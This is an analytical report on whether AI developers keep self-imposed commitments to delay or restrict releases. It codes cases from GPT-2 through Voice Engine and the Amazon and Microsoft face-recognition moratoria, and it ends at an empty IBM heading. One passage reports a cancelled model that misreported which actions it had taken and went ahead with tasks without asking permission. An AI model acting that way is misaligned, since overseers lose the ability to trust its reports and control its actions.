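# How often AI developers keep self-imposed commitments to delay or restrict releases

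## What counts as a commitment, and what counts as keeping it

In this report, a commitment is an AI developer's announcement that it will hold something back because it could do harm, where no law requires it to. The developer may delay a model, offer it only to customers it has vetted, refuse a class of buyers such as police forces, or put off training until some protection is ready. It can usually reverse the commitment. The record examined here runs from 2019 to December 2026.

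Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced one of the latest commitments on 30 November 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). The company wanted time to secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. How likely is a delay like this to last as long as the company said?

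### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters start such a question with a base rate, which is the share of past cases in a defined group that turned out a given way. The group is called the reference class. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) gives an example from the book *Superforecasting*, in which someone guesses whether the Renzetti family owns a pet. A good forecaster first looks up the share of American households (the reference class) that own one, about 62 percent (the base rate), and then adjusts that figure for details about the family, such as a garden or an allergic child.

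People tend to neglect the base rate when they have details about a single case. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which participants read personality sketches. One group heard that the sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the other heard the reverse, and both largely ignored the mix when they judged a single sketch. AI companies' announcements contain plenty of similar detail. According to Rojas, for instance, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance capabilities. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether companies kept their earlier promises.

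Choosing a reference class is harder than looking up the share of commitments kept within it. Beck cites the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who saw that a narrower class fits the case better until so few members remain that the share means little. Training delays announced by Anthropic would fit closely, but that class would be nearly empty. All promises by all companies would form a very large class whose members have little in common.

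Research on election pledges illustrates how much the rate of promise-keeping depends on which promises are counted. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) found that parties in government had at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59 percent. The rate was 89 percent for the 755 pledges to leave something as it was, and 56 percent for the rest. A promise to keep a model off the market looks at first like a pledge to leave things as they are, but it probably does not stay one for long, because each rival release makes it harder to keep. The 89 percent rate is therefore not a suitable estimate for such promises.

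Beck also warns against treating a decision as a random draw. If North Korea had tested long-range missiles in 5 percent of past years, 5 percent would be a fair starting estimate for next year, but the actual decision would depend on politics. The same applies to decisions by a company's board. Beck advises staying near the base rate unless underlying conditions have changed dramatically.

### The parts of a commitment

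To judge whether a developer kept a commitment, one has to know five things about it: what the developer is holding back, for how long or until what condition, who decides that the condition has been met, who can check, and whether there is an escape clause, which lets the developer set the commitment aside in stated circumstances.

Even what a developer has promised to hold back can be unclear. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes Anthropic's announcement as a delay in training, as does Rojas, who adds that the models already on sale are unaffected. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. If Anthropic released a model in December that it had finished training in October, it would break the promise Eadicicco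 describes but not the one Ortutay and Rojas describe. News summaries are therefore a poor basis for judging whether a developer kept its commitment, and the developer's own wording should take priority.

Dates are easier to judge than conditions. Anthropic's delay has a date, but Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Read literally, this commits Anthropic only to the date, so ending the delay in January would keep the promise whatever the state of the security work. Anthropic alone judges whether to wait longer. More broadly, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies, found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack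 clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

Outsiders can see when a product goes on sale, but they mostly learn that a training run has started when the company tells them. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommended that a promise to pause include arrangements for key stakeholders to verify what the developer does, or at least notice when it does nothing. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, still found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety policies, and no standard audit.

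Escape clauses address the worry that careful developers will stop while careless ones carry on. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) offers sample wording that lets a developer drop its commitments if someone who does not share them is close to building a more capable model. Under METR's stricter version, a developer should first exhaust the other ways of reducing the danger from its rivals. If it then goes ahead, it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the clause and that its own work is no longer safe. The Carnegie wording gives less assurance to anyone relying on the commitment, because it requires only a strong competitor, which a developer in this industry nearly always has.

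### Frontier safety frameworks

Many commitments to delay or restrict releases are conditional, meaning that the developer promises to act only if a stated event occurs. Since 2023 companies have gathered such promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model abilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for new protections or a halt. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, restricts use and monitors it in real time. Developers can't test for this ability by having a novice build a weapon, so they mostly test models on easier tasks. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore recommends a buffer,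 so that protections start when results come near the threshold.

The number of frameworks that contain a promise to stop depends on how strictly one reads them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is stricter, grading twelve frameworks on whether they contain a clear policy of putting development on hold when protections fall short. Four scored 50 percent, the highest mark, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. The marks are low because of how the policies are worded. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, which doesn't commit it to doing so. Meta did promise to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise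 wouldn't apply if a rival had already released something just as dangerous.

### Six outcome codes

Whether a developer kept a commitment can depend entirely on how the commitment was worded. For example, a hypothetical developer finishes a voice-cloning model in March and puts it on general sale on 1 September.

In the first example, the developer wrote in March that it would not sell the model before 1 September, and it kept that commitment. The model may be as useful to fraudsters as it was in the spring, but the developer had promised only to delay the sale.

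In the second example, the developer writes in March that it will not sell the model until an outside laboratory confirms that the model's watermark survives editing. By August, no laboratory has done so. The developer withdraws its commitment because competing products are already on the market. It posts a notice dropping the condition and starts selling the model on 1 September.

If two companies start selling equally dangerous models on the same day, and only one had promised to wait longer, only that company has broken a commitment. A high rate of kept commitments can therefore result from modest promises as easily as from reliable companies.

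Six codes cover the ways a commitment can stand or end. Every case below ends with its code and the reason for it.

| Code | Meaning | In the case of the voice model |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did what it said for as long as it said, or until the condition it had stated came true | Sales begin on 1 September, the date promised |
| Withdrawn | The developer openly cancelled or weakened the commitment before its term ended or its condition came true | A notice in August drops the watermark test |
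| Lapsed | The hold ended without an announcement, or without anyone showing that the stated condition had come true | The model appears in the shop and the developer never mentions the test |
| Breached | The developer acted against the commitment while it still stood | The developer sells to an advertising agency in June, with the promise still on its website |
| Untested | The event that would have triggered the commitment never occurred | The developer promised to suspend sales after a first proven fraud, and no fraud came to light |
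| Open | The hold or commitment is still running | It is July and the model is not on sale |

Anthropic's training delay, for instance, was open in early December 2026.

"Lapsed" and "breached" both describe a developer that goes ahead without having shown that its condition was met. The code is "breached" when evidence shows that the commitment still stood and the developer acted against it, and "lapsed" when the hold simply fades out or outsiders cannot tell what happened. A "lapsed" code therefore partly reflects how much the developer disclosed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when they scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They gave a zero wherever they did not find sufficient public documentation, and they acknowledged that a company might have done the work without publishing it.

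If a developer openly uses its escape clause, the commitment counts as "withdrawn," with a note that the wording allowed it. One could argue for "kept" because the company stayed within its own terms, but the code is "withdrawn" because a reader who had counted on the model being held back would have been wrong. There is no code for partly kept commitments, and one that a developer openly scales back also counts as "withdrawn." Thomson and colleagues used a more lenient test, since their headline figure of 59 percent for governing parties counts partly fulfilled pledges as fulfilled.

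None of the codes indicates whether the developer was right. A developer may withdraw a commitment because the danger turned out to be small, or keep one that never did any good.

### Which cases count

Researchers agree less often on what counts as a pledge than on whether a pledge was kept. When nine researchers separately coded part of one Canadian party's manifesto for Thomson and colleagues, pairs of them agreed on 74 percent of the pledges on average. When seven researchers judged whether pledges had been fulfilled, average agreement was 93 percent. The choice of what to count can greatly change the final figure. The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?* describes two studies of the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto. One found that 69 percent of the pledges were kept, or 48 percent after weighting them by what voters cared about. The other included more subjective statements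 and found that 29 percent were kept.

So the rules need fixing before the counting starts. A case enters the record if it meets four conditions:

- the developer made the statement itself, in public;
- the statement names something specific that the developer will hold back, so that evidence could show whether it did;
- the reason given is a danger from the technology or from its use;
- no law, government order or government request lies behind the hold.

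A statement with no end date or condition can still count as a commitment if it specifies what the developer is holding back. The commitment then stands until the developer says otherwise.

This report excludes holds that a government orders or requests, because their length depends largely on what the government wants. Requests are treated like orders because a company that needs contracts or permits from a state is seldom free to refuse. Frameworks are harder to classify because California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. But the developer still defines its own thresholds, so a promise to halt that goes beyond what the law demands counts as voluntary.

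This report also excludes ordinary product delays. A company that postpones a model because it does not work yet wants to end the delay as soon as it can, so counting such delays would add many promises that nobody was tempted to break. Some decisions are harder to classify because they involve both safety and product quality. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These behaviors are dangerous, but paying customers would also complain about them as defects. In such mixed cases, this report relies on the reason the developer gave in public. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was not reliable enough to release safely, so the cancellation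 is not treated as an ordinary product delay.

Vague statements of intent are the largest group to exclude. Thomson and colleagues set aside lines such as "we support fair treatment for all" because no evidence could show whether a party had done it. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast. The passage gives no amount or date, so almost any later pace would fit it. The November delay counts because it specifies a training run and a minimum length. Amodei's remark in the November essay that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely does not count, because no outsider could show that the company had come to believe this.

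The promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 likewise did not require them to delay or restrict a release. The companies promised to have their models tested for dangers, but Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not specify how the results would affect the decision to release. A company could find a serious danger in testing, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise.

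## Generative models held back from the public, 2019 to 2025

On 14 February 2019, four years before the White House promises, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a prompt for a page or more. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model. Google, Meta and OpenAI later held back other generative models, which produce text, pictures or speech.

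### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, training code and dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and was not sure that it was right. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave no date for releasing the withheld material. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in public after six months.

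In May 2019 OpenAI turned the refusal into what it called a staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next. The February version had 124 million parameters, or weights, the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

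With the May version, OpenAI listed factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others were likely to publish a copy, whether anyone was misusing the models already released, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. In August, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It didn't specify how much misuse it would tolerate, so outsiders couldn't tell in advance what result would lead it to withhold the full model.

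*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI staff followed websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, which the company attributed to press coverage in February, but the talk had declined by mid-May and those involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. This kind of monitoring works best on amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, who often plan in the open. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it can easily miss state agencies and sophisticated criminal groups. OpenAI's November statement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" therefore applied only to the people it could monitor.

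OpenAI's partners found more cause for concern. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector identified the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but the company estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. A detector with a 5 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 posts written by people.

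OpenAI nevertheless took the Cornell scores as a reason to go ahead, because the 774-million version, already public, had scored 6.72 and the final version would add little to that. The previous increase, from 6.07 for the 355-million version, had been more than three times as large. This reasoning will favour the next stage of almost any staged release, because each release raises the existing level of danger and the next increase looks small by comparison.

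#### Copies made during the hold

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, who had trained a full-size model in about a week on computers Google provided for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy announced that the copy would go public on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason against it. After talking with researchers, including some at OpenAI, Leahy decided not to publish it. The copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original. In *Addendum*, Leahy reported an error score of 43.79 on one standard test, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2.

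Soon after the August stage of OpenAI's release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done the work, using cloud computing worth about $50,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, which *CTRL* (2019) described as the largest language model yet made public.

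For about the last two months of the hold, a determined person could find elsewhere almost everything OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI admitted that larger models had come out since August, but said it was keeping to its plan for a new reason, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The hold lasted almost nine months but could have protected people for only about six. OpenAI's example may have helped the protection last that long, because Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the team behind a similar model named Grover both chose to withhold their larger versions that spring.

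#### Was the danger overstated?

Some researchers dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. In its view, the only news was that a text generator had improved because OpenAI had used more computers and data.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, made a more detailed case for release in its article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool, so Zhang argued that the best defence against GPT-2 was to let everyone see what it could do. Zhang also thought the text was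 too incoherent to be useful to criminals. In OpenAI's showpiece story, for example, a newly discovered herd of unicorns is named after its distinctive horn, yet each animal has four horns. One of GPT-2's creators weakened this second argument somewhat by pointing out that Zhang had linked to the wrong raw samples, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the showpieces.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied directly, objecting to the comparison with Photoshop because fakes had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended withholding the model on different grounds. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that the field would one day need many past examples of how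 to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create the first ones. That defence would hold even if GPT-2 was harmless. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the same magazine that the staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent.

The critics were right that the barrier was low. It is harder to tell from the events of 2019 whether the danger was small, because the full model was not public for most of the period in which OpenAI looked for misuse. Finding little misuse of the 124-million-parameter version that spring doesn't show how people would have used the 1.5-billion-parameter version if OpenAI had released it in February.

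After GPT-2, *staged release* became a standard term, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, uses the model to illustrate it. OpenAI itself, however, moved to tighter control. It offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through its own servers from June 2020, and it didn't publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. By then GPT-2 was used as a teaching exercise, and hobbyists could retrain it for a few hundred dollars.

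This case is coded as **kept** because OpenAI reported back after six months as promised, carried out the stages it had announced, and checked for the misuse it had named before starting each stage. OpenAI had presented the February decision as provisional from the start, so the May schedule was consistent with it, though someone who took the February announcement as an indefinite refusal would call the schedule a withdrawal.

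### Imagen, 2022 to 2024

Google announced Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, in May 2022, but did not release the code or a public demo. Google Research wrote on the project's web page that the model might have absorbed harmful stereotypes and that Google would not release it for public use "without further safeguards in place."

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) gives the reasons for withholding Imagen at more length. People could use such a model for harassment and misinformation. Part of the training data came from LAION-400M, a collection of web images in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs. In Google's early tests, the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Imagen was also worse at depicting people. Human judges preferred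 its pictures to real photographs about 39 percent of the time, and about 44 percent when the pictures contained no people. Quality was part of the reason for the hold, but most of the stated reasons concerned harm.

When Google made its announcement, OpenAI was already admitting about 1,000 testers a month to its own image generator, DALL-E 2, The Decoder reported. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which anyone with a good graphics card could run, and in September OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone. Google's hold therefore kept photorealistic image generation from the public for about three months at most, and after that it kept back only Google's version.

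Google relaxed the hold gradually. In November 2022 it announced two small demos for a test app. 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022) describes one that built imaginary cities and another that drew monsters. Neither required realistic images of people, which had given the researchers the most trouble. In May 2023 Google began offering Imagen to selected business customers. Yang (2023), in *Google Cloud advances generative AI at I/O*, mentions built-in content moderation but does not address Imagen's training data or its stereotypes. That December Google launched Imagen 2 for businesses. Android Central's *Google unveils Imagen 2 text-to-image generation for Vertex AI* describes it as generally available, but PetaPixel's *Google’s Latest AI Image Generator Does Text and Logos Too* (2023) reports that customers still had to join a tester programme and that Google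 had not disclosed what data it used.

Google released Imagen 2 broadly on 1 February 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Google powers up Bard with Gemini Pro and releases new AI tools*, 2024), adding it to its chatbot, Bard, in most countries. By then it had added content filters and an invisible watermark. Three weeks later it suspended pictures of people in the chatbot, now renamed Gemini, because results for historical scenes had included Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where this made no sense. An attempt to fix the stereotypes of 2022 had caused a new fault. Pictures of people returned that August with Imagen 3, at first for paying users.

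The code for this case is **lapsed**. The hold lasted about 20 months. Google had given the training data and stereotypes as reasons for it. The data was undisclosed, so outsiders could not tell whether Google had dealt with its problems, and the events of February 2024 suggest that Google had not learned to handle stereotypes. A lenient reader could still argue for "kept", since a content filter is a safeguard and Google had never specified which safeguards it meant.

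### LLaMA, 2023

Meta restricted access to LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that it announced on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use. Meta gave preventing misuse as one reason for these limits, but named no end date and no condition for wider release.

Within about a week, someone posted a public download link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down and kept vetting applicants, but by mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. Meta had not broken its commitment, but the leak shows a weakness in this kind of hold. Once a company hands out the weights, it relies on every recipient to keep them private, and it cannot cut off a user as it could if the model stayed on its own servers. The year before, Stability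 AI had meant to offer Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but they too leaked, after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for download and allowed commercial use. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission. Meta published safety tests of the new model, but it defended the open release mainly with the general argument that software becomes safer when more people can inspect it, which it could also have made in February.

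Rivals also contributed to this, though less than with Imagen. When Meta announced LLaMA, the public could already download BLOOM, a larger model from an international group of researchers, but it performed worse. In May 2023, a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that was a closer match for LLaMA. Meta also published the weights of its later Llama models, up to Llama 4 in April 2025.

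This case is coded as **withdrawn** because Meta gave the public a better model of the same line. Its vetting policy for the first LLaMA had lasted just under five months but was an effective barrier for only about a week. A strict reader could treat the original promise as still standing, since Meta never formally opened the first LLaMA to everyone, but that would make little sense to someone who had relied on the promise. Under the same rule, the release of Imagen 2 counts as the end of the hold on Imagen.

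### Voice Engine, from 2024

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company developed it in late 2022 and first used it for the preset voices in its products. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced that it would preview the cloning ability but not release it widely, citing the risk of impersonation, especially in an election year. A small group of partners had access, including a health system helping patients who had lost their speech. Partners had to get the consent of the person whose voice they copied and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

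OpenAI said it would use these trials and public discussion to decide whether and how to offer the tool at scale. This committed it only to considering a wider release, with no specific conditions that outsiders could later check. OpenAI also recommended measures for others to take, such as banks no longer identifying customers by voice, but it did not make the release depend on them.

Voice cloning was already on sale to the public when OpenAI made its announcement. The start-up ElevenLabs had launched a cloning service in January 2023, and within weeks internet users had made celebrities appear to utter racist abuse. In January 2024 a caller using a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. People could also download free models that copied a voice from a few seconds of audio. Withholding OpenAI's model could therefore do little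 to prevent another such incident, though it could keep the company from being linked to one.

A year after the announcement, OpenAI was still limiting the tool to trusted partners. Late in 2025 it offered custom voices to approved business customers, but not to the public, and required a recording of the speaker giving consent.

This hold is coded as **open**. At the end of 2025 it had lasted 21 months, longer than any of the others here, and OpenAI had not announced that it had made the decision it promised. The hold may also have cost its developer the least, since OpenAI could sell preset voices from the same technology throughout.

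### OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would publish an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2. He postponed it twice. Under the rules of this record, the first delay, in June, doesn't count as a commitment because researchers had made an unexpected advance and wanted time to include it. The second delay counts because it was for safety. On 11 July, days before the planned launch, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take. He was cautious because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are out.

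OpenAI released the model on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, along with a paper on the tests. To simulate an attacker with plenty of skill and computing power, OpenAI's researchers had trained the larger model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. It still stayed below the "high" level in OpenAI's frontier safety framework. It also added little to what other open-weight models could do, though it was slightly ahead of them on some biology tests. Outside experts had reviewed the method.

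That comparison with other models mattered because OpenAI was late to this market. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, released its very large Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the delay. If OpenAI had found a moderate danger in its model, it could have pointed out, as it had in the final stage of GPT-2's release, that other models already exposed the public to most of that danger.

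We code this commitment as **kept**. The hold lasted 25 days, and OpenAI published evidence that it had done the work it had given as the reason for the delay. The condition was easy to meet, since Altman had promised to run tests without saying what result would stop the release. OpenAI also judged the results itself.

| Model | Length of the hold | Did the developer show that its condition was met? | Had a rival released something similar? | Code |
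|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Almost 9 months, 2019 | Partly; it found no misuse among the people it could watch | From August 2019 | Kept |
| Imagen | About 20 months, 2022–24 | No | From August 2022 | Lapsed |
| LLaMA | Just under 5 months, 2023; a week in practice | It had set no condition | Weaker models from the start, a close match from May 2023 | Withdrawn |
| Voice Engine | 21 months by the end of 2025 | No | Before the hold began | Open |
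| OpenAI's open-weight model | 25 days, 2025 | Yes, by its own tests | Before the hold began | Kept |

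## Limits on face recognition at IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Axon and Meta

Between June 2019 and November 2021, five American companies promised to stop selling or using face recognition software, or to keep it from certain customers. These promises are much older than OpenAI's hold on Voice Engine, so they are better evidence of what happens after publicity fades and a large contract or new product comes along.

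Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a face vector or template, and measures how similar two such lists are. One-to-one matching compares a person with a single stored picture, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. One-to-many matching searches a database for people who resemble an unknown face and returns those whose similarity score passes a threshold. Police investigators mostly want one-to-many matching, where a wrong match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

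In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare every member of the US Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80 percent, which was too low for police work. The next year a US government laboratory found that many companies' algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and Black faces than for white ones.

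### Three announcements in June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against racist policing spread across the country. Two weeks later IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on face recognition within four days of one another.

IBM was first, on 8 June. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", as Axios reported in *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Krishna also opposed anyone's use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Peters (2020) reported in *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* that IBM would also stop developing and researching it. The letter gave no end date and no condition for offering the software again.

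On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition technology. Organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using Rekognition. Amazon hoped that Congress would pass rules during the year, but the moratorium did not depend on this.

A day later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promised not to sell face recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the promise to VentureBeat without adding detail, so Microsoft alone would judge whether a future law met his condition.

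Microsoft, IBM and Amazon did not give up much. Microsoft supplied no US police department at the time, and Smith said the promise was in keeping with past policy, according to The Hill's *Microsoft will not sell facial recognition tech to police without federal law*. The year before, Smith had said that Microsoft turned down a Californian agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. IBM's face recognition business brought in little revenue, CNBC reported that week. Amazon did have police customers, as the ACLU (2020) had revealed two years earlier, but the best known of them, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month. Campaigners called Amazon's moratorium a "public relations stunt", Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*.

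### Amazon: a moratorium with narrow terms

In May 2021, a few weeks before the one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice". It gave no reason or new end date, according to the Associated Press report carried by WHDH. Biometric Update noted in *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* that Congress had passed no rules and did not seem close to doing so. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future complained to Common Dreams (2021) that Amazon could now resume sales at any time.

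The moratorium still stood in May 2026, but it covers less than the announcement suggested. Under the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, it applies only to police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may use the feature to look for missing persons.

The moratorium has had these limits almost from the start. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms for its article *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The copy from 24 June 2020, two weeks after the announcement, did not mention a moratorium. The copy from 26 June did, but applied it only to criminal investigations. Amazon told the magazine that it had never relaxed the moratorium. That is true of the contract, but anyone who had read only the announcement would have expected all police use to stop.

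The terms also contain rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. For instance, a trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match in a way that affects civil liberties, and the agency must tell the public that it uses the technology. If the moratorium covered every agency that investigates crime, these rules would apply to nobody. Amazon may be keeping them for when the moratorium ends. Otherwise, "police department" must be a narrower category than "law enforcement agency", and the moratorium might not cover a federal body such as the FBI.

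In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found Amazon's Rekognition in a US Justice Department list of AI projects. The FBI planned to use it to search lawfully acquired images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil rights group, accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium. Amazon replied that many of Rekognition's features have nothing to do with faces and that nothing in the list indicated a violation. Customers use these features separately, so the FBI could search for guns without comparing faces. But when Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies and whether Amazon had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions, Amazon replied without addressing either question. The FBI declined to comment.

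In a more serious allegation, Charles Forrest, a former AWS account manager, claimed in an employment case that Amazon had sold Rekognition to British law enforcement. According to documents from the case, the Police National Database had run the software against millions of mugshots. Biometric Update had not verified the documents when it published *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon denied breaching the moratorium and says it dismissed Forrest for gross misconduct.

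The Financial Times separately reported that British police kept and used Rekognition after June 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon firm*. *Amazon firm* points out that Amazon never publicly promised to close existing police accounts. That is a weak defence, because Amazon had announced a moratorium on police use, which is broader than a stop to new sales, and neither the announcement nor the current terms limit the moratorium to the United States.

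The code for Amazon is **open**. Coding it "breached" would require evidence that a police department, with Amazon's consent, compared faces in a criminal investigation. The only evidence so far is an unverified allegation and a report that leaves unclear what the police used the software for. "Withdrawn" would fit if Amazon had first adopted the broad version as its policy and then cut it back, but only the narrow version ever appeared in its terms. The first year could be coded "kept" if it is counted as a separate promise, though the same doubt about Britain would apply.

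### Microsoft: waiting for Congress

Microsoft wrote its promise into the contract terms for Azure, its cloud platform. They forbid US police departments from using its face recognition services and other customers from using them on a department's behalf. Since 2022, new customers have also had to apply for access and describe how they intend to use it.

Generative models that can interpret images provided another way to recognize faces, but Microsoft banned US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for this purpose. In 2024 it went beyond its 2020 promise by barring police worldwide from using the service to identify people in real time through body or dashboard cameras.

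Critics have focused on the buyers Smith did not mention. Days after the announcement, the ACLU published emails showing that Microsoft had pitched face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA is a federal agency, not a police department, so Smith's wording left Microsoft free to pitch to it again. His wording also did not cover police forces abroad.

Smith's condition remains unmet. In February 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) endorsed a Senate bill to ban immigration officers from acquiring and using face recognition. The bill would not cover police departments, so even if it passed, it would hardly meet Smith's condition.

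Microsoft's promise is coded as **open**. It is the easiest of the five to code because Smith named the buyer and the condition, and the later contracts match what Smith said. But Microsoft has lost very little by making the promise, since it had no such customers.

### IBM: a return through a government contract

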